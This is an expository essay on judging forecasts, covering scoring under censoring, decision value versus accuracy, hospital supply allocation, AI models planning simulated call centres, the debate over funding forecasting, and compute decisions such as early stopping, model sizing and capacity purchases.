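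The CRPS covers a wider range of decisions. It adds up, over every level z, the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at most z. It therefore averages over both the level that matters to a user and the probability at which that user acts. The company's decision to reserve a second site if demand has more than a 20% chance of passing ten times today's is one point in this average.

Here too, what counts as equal weighting depends on the scale. If demand is measured as a multiple of today's, the range from 10 to 20 counts ten times as much as the range from 1 to 2. Scoring the logarithm of demand gives each doubling the same weight. Rival AI trends differ mostly in how fast things double, so the logarithm is usually the better default. But a company that pays for each extra chip may have good reason to score demand itself.

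### Milestones that have not arrived

Many AI forecasts give a date for a milestone, such as when the time horizon will reach one month. Many of these milestones will still be in the future when the forecasts are scored. Scoring only the forecasts whose milestones have arrived favours forecasters who expect everything early.

Suppose two forecasters each give the same probabilities for three different milestones, and someone scores them at the end of 2029. By then one milestone has arrived, in 2028, and the other two haven't. For each year-end, take the Brier score of the forecast that the milestone would have arrived by then, and add up the three years:

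| Forecaster | Chance by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Score if it arrives in 2028 | Score if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 30% | 1.22 | 0.12 |

The early forecaster scores much better on the one milestone that arrived, but the late forecaster has the better average over all three, 0.48 against 0.73 (lower is better). The two milestones that did not arrive are evidence against an 80% forecast, and leaving them out ignores that evidence.

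Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, developed the general version of this method at the Bureau of Meteorology. The scorer fixes a cut-off τ and treats every later date as simply "after τ", in both forecasts and outcomes. For a full distribution, the CRPS becomes

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds,

where t is the date of the event and F(s) is the forecast probability that it happens by date s. At the cut-off, the scorer knows whether the event had happened by each earlier date, so nothing in the formula is missing. The log score becomes −ln f(t) if the event happened before the cut-off, where f is the forecast density, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it didn't. Both versions are proper for the period up to the cut-off: forecasters do best by reporting what they believe about that period.

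The method also works when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. This matters for AI trends, because an S-curve with a low ceiling may never reach a milestone that an exponential reaches in two years. The scorer needs only the probabilities up to the cut-off, so "never" is scored the same as any date after it.

The same procedure works for quantiles, and for intervals whose ends are quantiles, but not for mean dates. Two forecasters may agree on every probability up to the cut-off and still have very different means, because one expects a much longer delay if the milestone comes after it. Nothing that happens before the cut-off can show which mean is better. Moss gave mean dates with 95% intervals for METR's trend, so a scorer using a 2030 cut-off could fairly assess the intervals but not the means. Anyone who wants a fair assessment later should therefore publish a median or, better,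 the whole distribution.

Taggart and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated products, each of which failed after three stages of random length, averaging three, two and one months. Three forecasters knew how long the first two stages of each product would last. One also had the right distribution for the third stage, a pessimist assumed it would last half as long on average, and an optimist assumed three times as long. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those products put the pessimist first, with a CRPS of 0.24 against 0.32 for the forecaster with the right distribution. The method ranked the forecaster with the right distribution first at cut-offs of both 6 and 12 months.

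The order of the others depended on the cut-off. A fourth forecaster knew only the length of the first stage but had the right distribution for the rest. This forecaster scored worse than the optimist at 6 months (0.44 against 0.38) and slightly better at 12 months (0.92 against 0.94). The optimist's extra knowledge was most useful for early failures, while the excessive optimism did more harm later. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could therefore choose which of the two scored better. The method also assumes the same cut-off for every case, measured from when the forecast was made, so forecasts from different years need scoring after the same number of years, even if more is known about the older ones.

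The Bureau's flood forecasts show that the method can work even when most of the events never happen. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predicted when rivers would pass certain flood levels over the following seven days. At one site, the river didn't pass even the minor flood level within the week for more than 81% of the 665 times the systems issued forecasts. The difference between the systems' average scores at that level, 3.3 and 3.7 hours, was still statistically significant.

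Taggart and colleagues say explicitly that these scores don't measure accuracy for users whose decisions depend on dates after the cut-off. Suppose two forecasters give a milestone the same probability for every date up to the end of 2029, reaching 30%. One thinks it will almost certainly arrive by 2032, and the other thinks that if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, it probably never will. With a cut-off at the end of 2029, they get the same score whatever happens, although they would give opposite advice to someone planning a power station for 2032.

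A late quantile causes the same problem. In the simulation, two forecasters with very different knowledge had almost the same score for their 90% quantiles at 6 months, because both quantiles were past the cut-off in about 97% of cases. A planner with a distant deadline can wait for a later cut-off, or assume that whoever forecast the near future well will also forecast the more distant future well. That assumption is weak for AI trends, because curves that agree for two years can differ by decades in their later forecasts.

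## The case for judging forecasts by decision value

A planner with one choice to make can judge a forecast by its decision value, which is the difference between how things turn out after acting on the forecast and how they would have turned out otherwise. The planner doesn't need a score that averages over people with different stakes. There are serious objections to using decision value, though it seems the obvious way to judge a forecast.

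### What a forecast adds to a decision

The calculation needs a list of choices, a list of outcomes, a payoff u(a, y) for making choice a when the outcome is y, and a default a₀, which is what the decision-maker would do without the forecast. Let a_F be the choice with the highest expected payoff according to the forecast F. Once the outcome arrives, the forecast's realised value is

V = u(a_F, y) − u(a₀, y)

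and the regret is

R = max u(a, y) − u(a_F, y),

where the maximum is over all the choices. The sum V + R is the gap between the best choice and the default, which is the same for every forecast. Realised value and regret therefore rank forecasts of the same outcome identically. But only value shows whether a forecast did harm, because regret is never negative.

The expected value, before a forecast arrives, is the average of V over possible forecasts and outcomes. This average depends on whose probabilities are used. Acting on a forecast never looks worse than the default under the forecast's own probabilities, because a_F is the best choice under them. A credible estimate therefore needs a track record or some other independent source.

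Suppose an organisation that tests AI models can pay 2 for a set of harder tasks. If AI models outgrow its present tasks this year and it has no new ones ready, it loses 10. It should buy the tasks if the chance of this is above 20%. Over many comparable years the chance is 14%, so by default it doesn't buy. It can subscribe to a forecast that gives one of two probabilities each year. All the forecasts in the table are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens exactly as often as they imply. (The numbers are invented.)

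| Forecast | How often it gives the higher number | Brier score | Yearly value if tasks cost 2 | Yearly value if tasks cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14% | – | 0.1204 | 0 | 0 |
| 13% or 23% | 10% | 0.1195 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1% or 19% | 72% | 0.1139 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5% or 50% | 20% | 0.0880 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At a price of 2, the forecast of 1% or 19% is worth nothing. Both numbers are below 20%, so the organisation never buys and a_F always equals a₀. Any forecast that changed no choice would also be worth nothing, however accurate. The forecast of 13% or 23% is less accurate but has a small positive value, because one year in ten it leads to a purchase that is worthwhile on average.

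The forecast of 5% or 50% has an expected value of 0.6 a year, although its realised value is zero in four years out of five. In the remaining years the organisation buys the tasks, and half of those purchases gain 8 while the other half lose 2. Perfect foresight would be worth 1.12 a year, the most any forecast could be worth.

### The argument in four steps

The case for judging forecasts by decision value runs as follows:

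1. People make forecasts to guide choices.
2. Ranking forecasts by accuracy doesn't settle how they rank by value.
3. When we know what choice someone faces, we can estimate a forecast's value for it.
4. So we should judge forecasts by their value.

The claim about rankings is the firmest of these. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) proves it with an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and a prediction market charges 0.50 for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the truth, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 against 0.33, but bets against the event and loses an average of 0.10 per contract. The second bets on the event and gains an average of 0.10.

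A forecast's value also depends on what the decision-maker already knows. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was modestly less accurate than the prices on a set of heavily traded prediction markets, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than either. The system's forecasts could therefore have helped someone who already had the market prices, even though the prices were the better single source.

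Invented bets can't show how often the two rankings differ in practice. Hospital forecasts from the COVID-19 pandemic give a better idea.

### Sharing out hospital supplies

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, considered an official dividing K units of a medical supply among N places. Place i gets x_i units and turns out to need y_i. The official wants to minimise the total unmet need, Σ max(0, y_i − x_i).

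One more unit helps place i only if its need exceeds its allocation, x_i. If the forecast probability of a shortage is higher in one place than in another, moving a unit there lowers the expected total shortage. At the best allocation, the probability of running short is therefore the same everywhere. Each place gets the amount at the same quantile level of its own forecast, and the official picks the level at which the amounts add up to the total supply, K.

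The allocation score is the unmet need that results, minus the part that nobody could have avoided:

S = Σ max(0, y_i − x_i) − max(0, Σ y_i − K)

This is the regret, so zero is a perfect score. In one example from Gerding and colleagues, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. With 10 units to share, the best split is 2 and 8. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, the official is 2 units short, but 1 of those was unavoidable, so the score is 1. Doubling both means changes neither the split nor the score, because an official with a fixed supply needs to know only how the places compare.

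Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, made two weeks ahead for every US state and Washington, DC, during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed a national supply of 15,000 units and a need equal to that day's admissions. They compared the results with the weighted interval score, a standard measure that approximates the CRPS. Lower is better on both scores. The last column of the table shows 464 minus each allocation score, where 464 is the average score for dividing the supply in proportion to population.

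| Forecast | Weighted interval score (rank) | Allocation score (rank) | Gain over dividing by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 70 (2) | 389 (1) | 75 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 87 (4) | 483 (2) | −19 |
| CU-select | 81 (3) | 502 (3) | −38 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 67 (1) | 526 (4) | −62 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 93 (5) | 594 (5) | −130 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 112 (7) | 643 (6) | −179 |
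| MUNI-ARIMA | 116 (8) | 707 (7) | −243 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 110 (6) | 929 (8) | −465 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 155 (9) | 1,473 (9) | −1,009 |

Averaged over 13 weeks, the two scores rank the forecasts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). The same four forecasts lead on both scores. But the most accurate forecast ranks only fourth for allocation, and an official who picked it would have done worse than one who ignored the forecasts and divided the supply by population. The only one of the nine forecasts to beat that default was an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams.

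Whether a forecast counts as useful depends on what officials would have done without it. COVIDhub-baseline represents one such default, projecting the latest admissions forward unchanged. If officials would otherwise have followed the latest numbers, four of the forecasts would have helped them instead of one, though the forecasts would rank in the same order.

The two scores could disagree much more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, the rank correlation between them across ten forecasts was only 0.33. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to the outcome in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select predicted too few admissions overall but had the best allocation score because it estimated the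 states' relative needs more accurately.

This is good evidence that the choice of score can matter, though it comes from one wave and a hypothetical decision. The teams also didn't know they would be scored this way, and a team that had known about the supply problem might have worked harder on the differences between states. Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 quantiles each team submitted, and they acknowledge that the score isn't proper when applied afterwards like this.

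### Many users and unknown uses

One objection to judging forecasts by decision value is that a public forecast has many users with different payoffs. Gerding and colleagues accept this and doubt that any single score would suit everyone. They also point out that some users, such as officials who want to keep the public informed, may be unable to state a payoff at all. They suggest using decision-based scores alongside the standard ones.

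When payoffs vary along one dimension, a scorer can average over that dimension. Gerding and colleagues did this for the size of the supply, which an official might not know in advance. For the forecasts of 3 January, they varied it from 200 to 60,000 units. With every supply level weighted equally, CU-select still ranked first, but JHUAPL-Gecko moved ahead of the COVIDhub ensemble, which had ranked above it at 15,000 units. As with the Brier score, averaging over enough different users gives an ordinary proper score.

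Uses that nobody has thought of yet are harder to account for. In the example of the testing organisation, suppose the price of new tasks falls from 2 to 1. The threshold for buying falls to 10%, so the default is now to buy. The forecast of 1% or 19%, which was worth nothing, is now worth 0.25 a year because the organisation can safely skip the purchase when the forecast is 1%. The forecast of 13% or 23% loses all its value, so anyone who had kept only that forecast because it was worth more at the old price would no longer have the useful one.

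This is a strong argument for asking forecasters to publish whole distributions and for scoring them with a measure like the CRPS or the log score. It is a much weaker argument against also calculating a forecast's value for decisions that people already face, because someone who must choose this month gains little from the forecast's possible usefulness to others later.

### Luck over a few decisions

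Realised value is a very noisy measure. The forecast of 5% or 50% is clearly worth having at a price of 2, but there is a 59% chance that it will show no gain over five years. It would take about 72 independent decisions before its average gain was likely to be two standard errors above zero. Most organisations make far fewer decisions of any one kind.

Accuracy scores also depend on luck, although people often cite the role of luck in decision value as a reason to prefer them. On the same yearly events, it would take about 112 years to show just as clearly that this forecast has a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 14%. The advantage of accuracy scores is that forecasters can be tested on many questions that no decision depends on. Even those may not be enough to show an improvement over a strong competitor. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the possible improvement over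 a heavily traded prediction market is only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. If the scores varied as much as they do in the example, detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take about 1,200 questions.

Replaying the decision many times is a better way to reduce the role of luck. This requires a model of what would have happened under each choice, so the result depends partly on the model's assumptions.

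### When forecasters make the plans

In November, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) took this approach in *RehearsalBench*. They built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records, used it to create 14 fictional banks, and asked ten AI models to manage them. Each model first chose a plan, such as moving staff to busier hours or adding an AI voice agent. Then, in a fresh conversation, it forecast the effects of a fixed list of changes, which was the same for every model. Siddiqui and Perera replayed every plan on the same 200 sequences of simulated calls, so no plan could win by getting an easy week.

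The score for plans is decision value with a default of changing nothing. If U is the average payoff, after subtracting the costs of staff, the changes themselves, repeat calls and lost callers, then

decision value = 100 · (U(plan) − U(no change)) / (−U(no change)).

A score of 5 means the plan cost 5% less than changing nothing would have. A plan that broke the bank's minimum service requirement scored zero.

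For the forecasts, each AI model gave intervals that it expected to contain the true effect 80% of the time. The score adds an interval's width to ten times the distance by which it missed, if it did. Siddiqui and Perera report the improvement over a forecast of no effect, where 100% would be perfect. These are the results for six of the nine AI models that finished enough runs for a ranking:

| AI model | Decision value of its plans | Improvement in its forecasts |
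|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.7% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 53% |

The best forecaster also made the best plans, and the worst forecaster made the worst ones. For the forecasters in between, accuracy and plan value were only loosely related. Luna forecast better than Qwen, for example, but its plans were worth far less. The statistical tests clearly separate only two groups of planners: seven AI models whose plans saved 5–7%, and Luna and Gemini.

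The gap has little to do with forecasting. A manager can know roughly what each change would do and still fail to find a good combination. Gemini left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where some change would have helped. Luna's plans cost more than changing nothing in 43% of its runs, and made about five changes each to the staff roster, compared with 46 in Astra's.

RehearsalBench therefore measures the value of a decision-maker, and forecasting is only part of that. The allocation score isolates the value of a forecast by applying the same decision rule to every forecast. Nobody has applied a common rule to RehearsalBench's forecasts, for example by giving Luna's to a better planner, so we don't know how valuable they would have been to someone else.

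Every AI model also greatly overestimated how many customers would call again after dealing with a voice agent, predicting an increase of 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, against 0.10 in the simulation. This error may have mattered less for the plans, since an error matters only if it changes the plan, and the best plans that Siddiqui and Perera found by computer search consisted mostly of staffing changes. The same error could be expensive for a manager deciding only whether to buy the voice agent.

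One result supports judging forecasts by accuracy. Siddiqui and Perera also had 12 AI models forecast the effects of 33 real changes at organisations, disguised so that the models were less likely to recognise them. The forecasters' ranking on the simulated banks had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on the real changes, although the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.50. Accuracy in one setting was thus a good guide to accuracy in another, which is what people need if they do not yet know how they will use the forecasts. Part of this agreement may reflect how well the AI models judge their own uncertainty. No comparable test has measured the value of the models' plans in real call centres.

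### Rewards for persuasion

If forecasters earn money or prestige from changing decisions, they may learn to persuade rather than to inform. The danger depends on how someone measures value. Suppose a judge works out which choice the forecast recommends and scores the payoff of that choice. A forecaster who believes F then has no reason to report anything else, say G, because

E_F[u(a_F, Y)] ≥ E_F[u(a_G, Y)].

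By definition, a_F is the best choice for someone who believes F, so any score built this way is proper, including the allocation score when forecasters know about it in advance.

Scoring by decision value is proper but not strictly proper, though. A forecaster who believes the testing organisation faces a 1% chance could report 19% and get the same score, because the organisation wouldn't buy the tasks in either case. Scoring by value alone therefore gives forecasters no reason to be careful about details that don't affect the current choice, whereas the Brier and log scores do. Those details may matter when prices change.

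Rewarding forecasters for observed changes in decisions is much riskier. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 15% but reports 25%. The organisation responds by buying the tasks for 2 and avoids an expected loss of 1.5, so it is 0.5 worse off on average. A funder who counted changed decisions would record this as a success.

### Value that comes from the reasoning

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that the usual incentives waste most of this value. This challenges the definition of decision value as well as accuracy scores, because no formula gives the best choice under an explanation. A planner might reject a forecast's probability but still learn from its reasoning that a supplier could fail.

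In principle, the definition can include this by comparing the choices people make with the whole forecast, including its reasons, to those they make without it. But then the judge has to observe real people, ideally in an experiment that gives the reasons to only some of them. Persuasive writing also becomes an advantage again.

Some forecasts also have purposes other than guiding a particular choice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, one commenter describes an AI forecasting exercise that Epoch AI later analysed. According to the commenter, the exercise was meant to establish common knowledge about what people expected and to find out who forecasts accurately, not to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions. Accuracy is the right measure for finding good forecasters. It would be unfair to fault such an exercise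 for not changing this year's decisions, although its organisers presumably hope that someone will later make better decisions by listening to the forecasters who proved accurate.

People make many forecasts, but not all, to guide choices. The conclusion therefore applies only to forecasts meant for a known decision. For these, value to that decision should count for more than average accuracy.

### Have AI forecasts improved any decisions?

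Researchers have long wanted AI forecasts to be both accurate and useful. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts to propose research questions and then to rate them from 1 to 5. These were the three that the experts considered most important:

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
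| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |

No more than 12 people rated each question, so the ranking by importance means little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also proposed an inexpensive but useful study in which researchers would show policy professionals and executives past forecasting targets and ask which ones they would have wanted. They observed that extrapolating a trend is easy, but that it is hard to find an indicator that has enough data and measures something important to decision-makers.

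Six years later, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also argued, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* from the research organisation RAND, that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a policy would make it less likely. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of how AI capabilities would develop under different levels of investment.

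This points to a gap in the definition of decision value given above, which assumes that the choice doesn't change the outcome. Gerding and colleagues state the same assumption, so they exclude vaccines, which reduce the number of people who fall ill. When a choice affects the outcome, the planner needs a separate forecast for each choice and can later check only one of them against events. A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around.

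They are also sceptical about very precise dates, and consider the difference between artificial general intelligence arriving in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence" compared with the broad shift towards earlier forecasts. They recommend policies that make sense on any timeline, such as building up governments' technical expertise. If a policy is the best choice under every plausible forecast, forecasts add no value to the decision to adopt it.

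Sarma and colleagues raise this problem and answer that better forecasting shows what to watch and when to reconsider the policies that depend on timing. This is reasonable, but it limits the value of forecasts to those policies. A difference of three years might not change what a government does to build expertise, but it might change a company's commitments to buy compute.

The sharpest public criticism is that forecasting hasn't improved decisions enough to justify its funding. In 2026 the *Manifund Essay Prize* invited essays on how to turn forecasts into better decisions, remarking that this didn't seem to be happening despite heavy investment. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* answers that funders should give up on forecasting. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction-market site Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism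 movement have spent nearly $100 million on it. The author argues that this much money should have produced clear examples of forecasts that led to better decisions, just as other charities can point to malaria deaths prevented or hens freed from cages. Much of the funding went to platforms and tools, which the author takes as a sign that few people were willing to pay for forecasts on important questions.

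The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants, replied in the comments that forecasting research has informed some very important decisions. The institute works directly with government agencies and leading AI companies, the chief executive wrote, but confidentiality prevents it from publishing many of the details, so it shows case studies to its funders instead. One example it can discuss fairly openly is a funder's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's forecasts helped inspire.

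Confidentiality is a believable explanation, since companies and security officials rarely publish how they reach decisions, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Another commenter objected that the institute's defenders never show whether its influence was good or bad. Even full disclosure of that influence would show only that a_F differed from a₀, not that V was positive. The institute also has targets for how often prominent publications cite it. Citations are public, but they are an even weaker measure of decision value than influence, and targeting them favors forecasts that people like to quote.

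The critic's evidence also has limits. We would expect a lack of public successes if forecasts were useless, but also if they had improved a few confidential decisions. And if forecasts are valuable mainly because they occasionally change a choice, most will have no visible effect even when the programme as a whole is worthwhile. An older exchange, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, suggests a better test by naming a decision that a forecast could change. One participant argued that forecasting AI risk could be very valuable to the Future Fund, a large donor, because a high enough estimate might lead it to spend almost all its money on AI.

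A commenter who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, proposed that forecasters estimate the total by pooling their confidential projects. They would ask what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts inform, and how much the forecasts change it. The commenter was confident that interested organisations together spend over $100 billion a year, but thought that the vast majority would do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

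If forecasts informed just 1% of $100 billion in spending and made that share 10% more effective, they would repay the $100 million in a year. The critic is right to distrust calculations that multiply a huge sum by a small guessed percentage, because nobody has measured either the 1% or the 10%. The same commenter knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

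## Three compute decisions that rest on forecasts

Compute decisions are a good test of whether forecasts are useful, because the losses from a wrong decision can often be calculated. A developer has to decide when to abandon a training run, how large a model to train on a given budget, and how much capacity to order a year or two ahead. The losses can range from a few hours of computing, if it abandons a good run, to bankruptcy, if it orders far too much capacity.

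### Stopping a training run

People who tune neural networks train many versions and keep the best. Most versions end up worse than the best one so far, so stopping them early frees compute for others. Domhan and colleagues based a stopping rule on their extrapolated curves. After T rounds of training, it uses the predictive distribution to calculate

P(y_t > y_best | y₁, …, y_T)

for every remaining round t, where y_t is the run's accuracy after t rounds and y_best is the best accuracy of any run so far. If this probability is 5% or less for every remaining round, the run stops.

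The 5% threshold is right when a new record is worth 20 times the cost of finishing the run, including what the same compute could achieve in another run. That cost falls as the run proceeds. If 5% is right at the start, the threshold should be about 1% when a fifth of the training remains, so a constant 5% threshold stops too many runs that are nearly done.

Good calibration ensures that at most about one stopped run in 20 would have beaten the record at any given later round. But the rule may still stop a much larger share of the runs that would have beaten it. If 10 runs in 100 would have done so and the rule stops 80 runs, it may stop as many as 4 of the 10.

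Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, tested the rule with forecasts from LC-PFN, their network trained on invented curves. They used 53 tasks involving tables, images, text and proteins. For each task, they tried the candidates in 40 random orders, with enough compute for 20 full runs. A stopped run could not resume. Regret was the gap between the best result so far and the best result from any run on the task.

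On two of the four collections of tasks, the rule reached the same average regret about 3.3 times as fast as letting every run finish. It was 2 to 6 times as fast on 45 of the 53 tasks and up to twice as fast on another five. The forecasts took at most a minute per experiment. Checking after every round worked better on average than checking at only four points, so the time saved seems to have outweighed the extra wrong stops.

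The rule failed on the remaining three tasks, all from the image benchmark NAS-Bench-201, and so did the simpler rule of stopping after several rounds without improvement. Accuracy curves on that benchmark have a bend unlike anything in LC-PFN's training data, which combined only three formulas. In a separate test of forecasts, the older method with 11 formulas did best on these curves when it saw only their beginning. More formulas might have helped, but the stopping experiment didn't include the older method.

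The savings also depend on what the forecasts are compared with. Leading tuning software in 2023 used successive halving, which trains many versions briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest further. Adriaensen and colleagues didn't test forecasts against this method, so they showed only that forecasts beat naive rules.

### Dividing a budget between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. Training compute is roughly proportional to N·D, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the budget allows.

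The cost of a wrong balance is easiest to see in a symmetric version of the Chinchilla law, L = A/N^a + B/D^a + E. At the best split, the first two terms are equal. If the model is m times too large, the first term shrinks by a factor of m^a and the second grows by the same factor. This multiplies excess loss by

(m^a + m^(−a))/2.

A model that is m times too small has the same excess loss. With an exponent of 0.36, the results are as follows:

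| Error in model size | Rise in excess loss | Extra compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1% | 6% |
| 3 times | 7.9% | 53% |
| 10 times | 36% | 460% |

For small errors, the rise is about (a·ln m)²/2, so halving the error in ln m removes about three-quarters of it. Forecasts therefore only need to be roughly right, which makes this problem far easier than predicting how much compute a target loss requires, where near-equal fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

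As the last column shows, getting the model size wrong by a factor of 1.5 on a $1 billion run wastes almost $60 million. The waste is this large because excess loss at the best split falls only as compute to the power −0.18, so undoing even a small rise in loss takes a lot of compute.

Averaging works well for this decision. Suppose two laws are equally likely to be right and give model sizes that differ by a factor of nine. Following either one has a 50% chance of raising excess loss by 33% and otherwise doesn't raise it, so the average rise is about 16%. The geometric mean of the two sizes is off by a factor of three whichever law is right, but it raises excess loss by only 7.9%.

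Real disagreements have been almost this large. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, but the exponent in the Chinchilla study two years later was 0.50. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference changes the recommended size by a factor of 4.9. By the symmetric formula, an error of that size raises excess loss by 17%, which takes 2.4 times the compute to undo. More recently, the Chinchilla and Skaling laws have differed by a factor of ten in the ratio of data to parameters. That changes model size by a factor of 3.2 and raises excess loss by 8.7%.

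*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) cites work that attributes most of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 estimates to learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and ways of counting compute. Better trial runs would have fixed the problem more reliably than averaging the two exponents. Zhao and Ren also offer corrections for estimates from small runs. On 245 Chinchilla runs, these lowered the estimated exponent from 0.67 to 0.56 or 0.53, depending on the method, and cut regret at high compute by 56.8% or 76.4%.

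Those cuts are relative, and the original regret may not have been large. If 0.53 is right, using 0.67 over a hundredfold increase in compute makes the model 1.9 times too large. Under the symmetric formula, this raises excess loss by only 2.8%, although offsetting it would take 17% more compute.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, give absolute figures for a related choice. They studied models that answer questions about images. The budget here is the compute for answering, which a developer can spend on a larger language model or on more visual tokens, the pieces into which the system divides an image. They fitted a law of the Chinchilla form, with visual tokens in place of training data, to 26 models on four benchmarks. They then used it to choose among combinations of model and image size that they had left out of the fit. The table gives the regret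 of each way of choosing, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Way of choosing | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted error among the available combinations | 0.76 | 2.74 |
| Available combination nearest to the calculated ideal | 2.33 | 7.71 |
| Three fixed rules that ignore the law | 4.09 to 7.56 | 12.23 to 20.14 |

The first two rows use the same fitted law, so their forecasts are identical. Their regret differs threefold because Zhao and colleagues turned the forecasts into choices differently in each row.

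The choices were good even though some of the parameters were very uncertain. For the InternVL family of models, larger images hardly increased the number of visual tokens, so 9 of the 12 estimates of the family's visual exponent hit the upper limit of the search. Mixing in a more complex law wouldn't have helped. The one alternative that fitted better reduced the squared error by 3%, but its BIC was 115 points worse, so it would have had almost no weight in a mixture weighted by BIC.

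### How much capacity to buy

Capacity is a harder problem because a company has to order it before knowing demand. Suppose each unit costs c and earns v if customers use it. A company that buys x units and then meets demand of y makes a profit of

v·min(x, y) − c·x.

One more unit always costs c but earns v only if demand exceeds x, so it adds v·P(y > x) − c on average. The company should keep buying while this is positive, which means until the probability that demand is at most x reaches

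(v − c)/v.

It should buy up to that quantile of the predictive distribution. This is the quantile loss again, where each missing unit costs v − c and each idle unit costs c.

The company with three demand trends can now decide how much to order. Posterior support was 12% for the trend that levels off at 3 times today's demand, 29% for the steady trend to 8 times and 59% for the accelerating trend to 20 times. Let c = 1. The middle columns show profit when v = 1.5:

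| Units bought | If demand is 3 | If demand is 8 | If demand is 20 | Average profit, v = 1.5 | Average profit, v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 6.0 |
| 8 (steady trend) | −3.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.10 | 14.2 |
| 14.5 (the mixture's mean) | −10 | −2.5 | 7.25 | 2.35 | 19.2 |
| 20 (best-supported trend) | −15.5 | −8 | 10 | 1.72 | 23.4 |

At v = 1.5, the company should buy up to the one-third quantile of demand, which is 8, because demand has a 12% chance of being at most 3 and a 41% chance of being at most 8. If the weights are right, this earns 1.38 more on average than following the best-supported trend. Buying the mean earns less than buying 8 and loses much of the benefit of averaging the trends, even though the mean is the best forecast under squared error.

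At v = 3, the company should buy up to the two-thirds quantile, which is 20. It would buy the same amount using only the best-supported trend, so averaging doesn't change the decision. The best purchase switches from 8 to 20 when v reaches 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

That switching point depends on the weights. Earlier, allowing a tenfold wider range for the accelerating trend's curvature reduced that trend's weight to 13%. With that weight, v would have to reach 7.7 before buying 20 became the best choice. So at v = 3, the width of the prior on curvature determines whether the company orders 8 units or 20.

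### When the company can't afford the worst case

Maximising average profit makes sense for a company that can survive its bad years. At v = 3, buying 20 units gives the highest average profit but loses 11 if demand levels off at 3. Suppose any loss above 5 would bankrupt the company. It can buy at most 14 units, which cost 14 and earn 9 when demand is 3, for a loss of 5. This limit reduces average profit from 23.4 to 18.8.

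The levelling-off trend sets this limit with only 12% of the weight. The limit would be the same at 5% or 30%, but it would disappear if the company had left that trend off its list. The weight does matter if the company accepts a small chance of ruin. If it accepts at most 10%, it can't buy 20 unless it uses the alternative priors, which lowered the trend's weight to 9%.

A real company would also have to allow for noise around each trend, which might take demand below 3.

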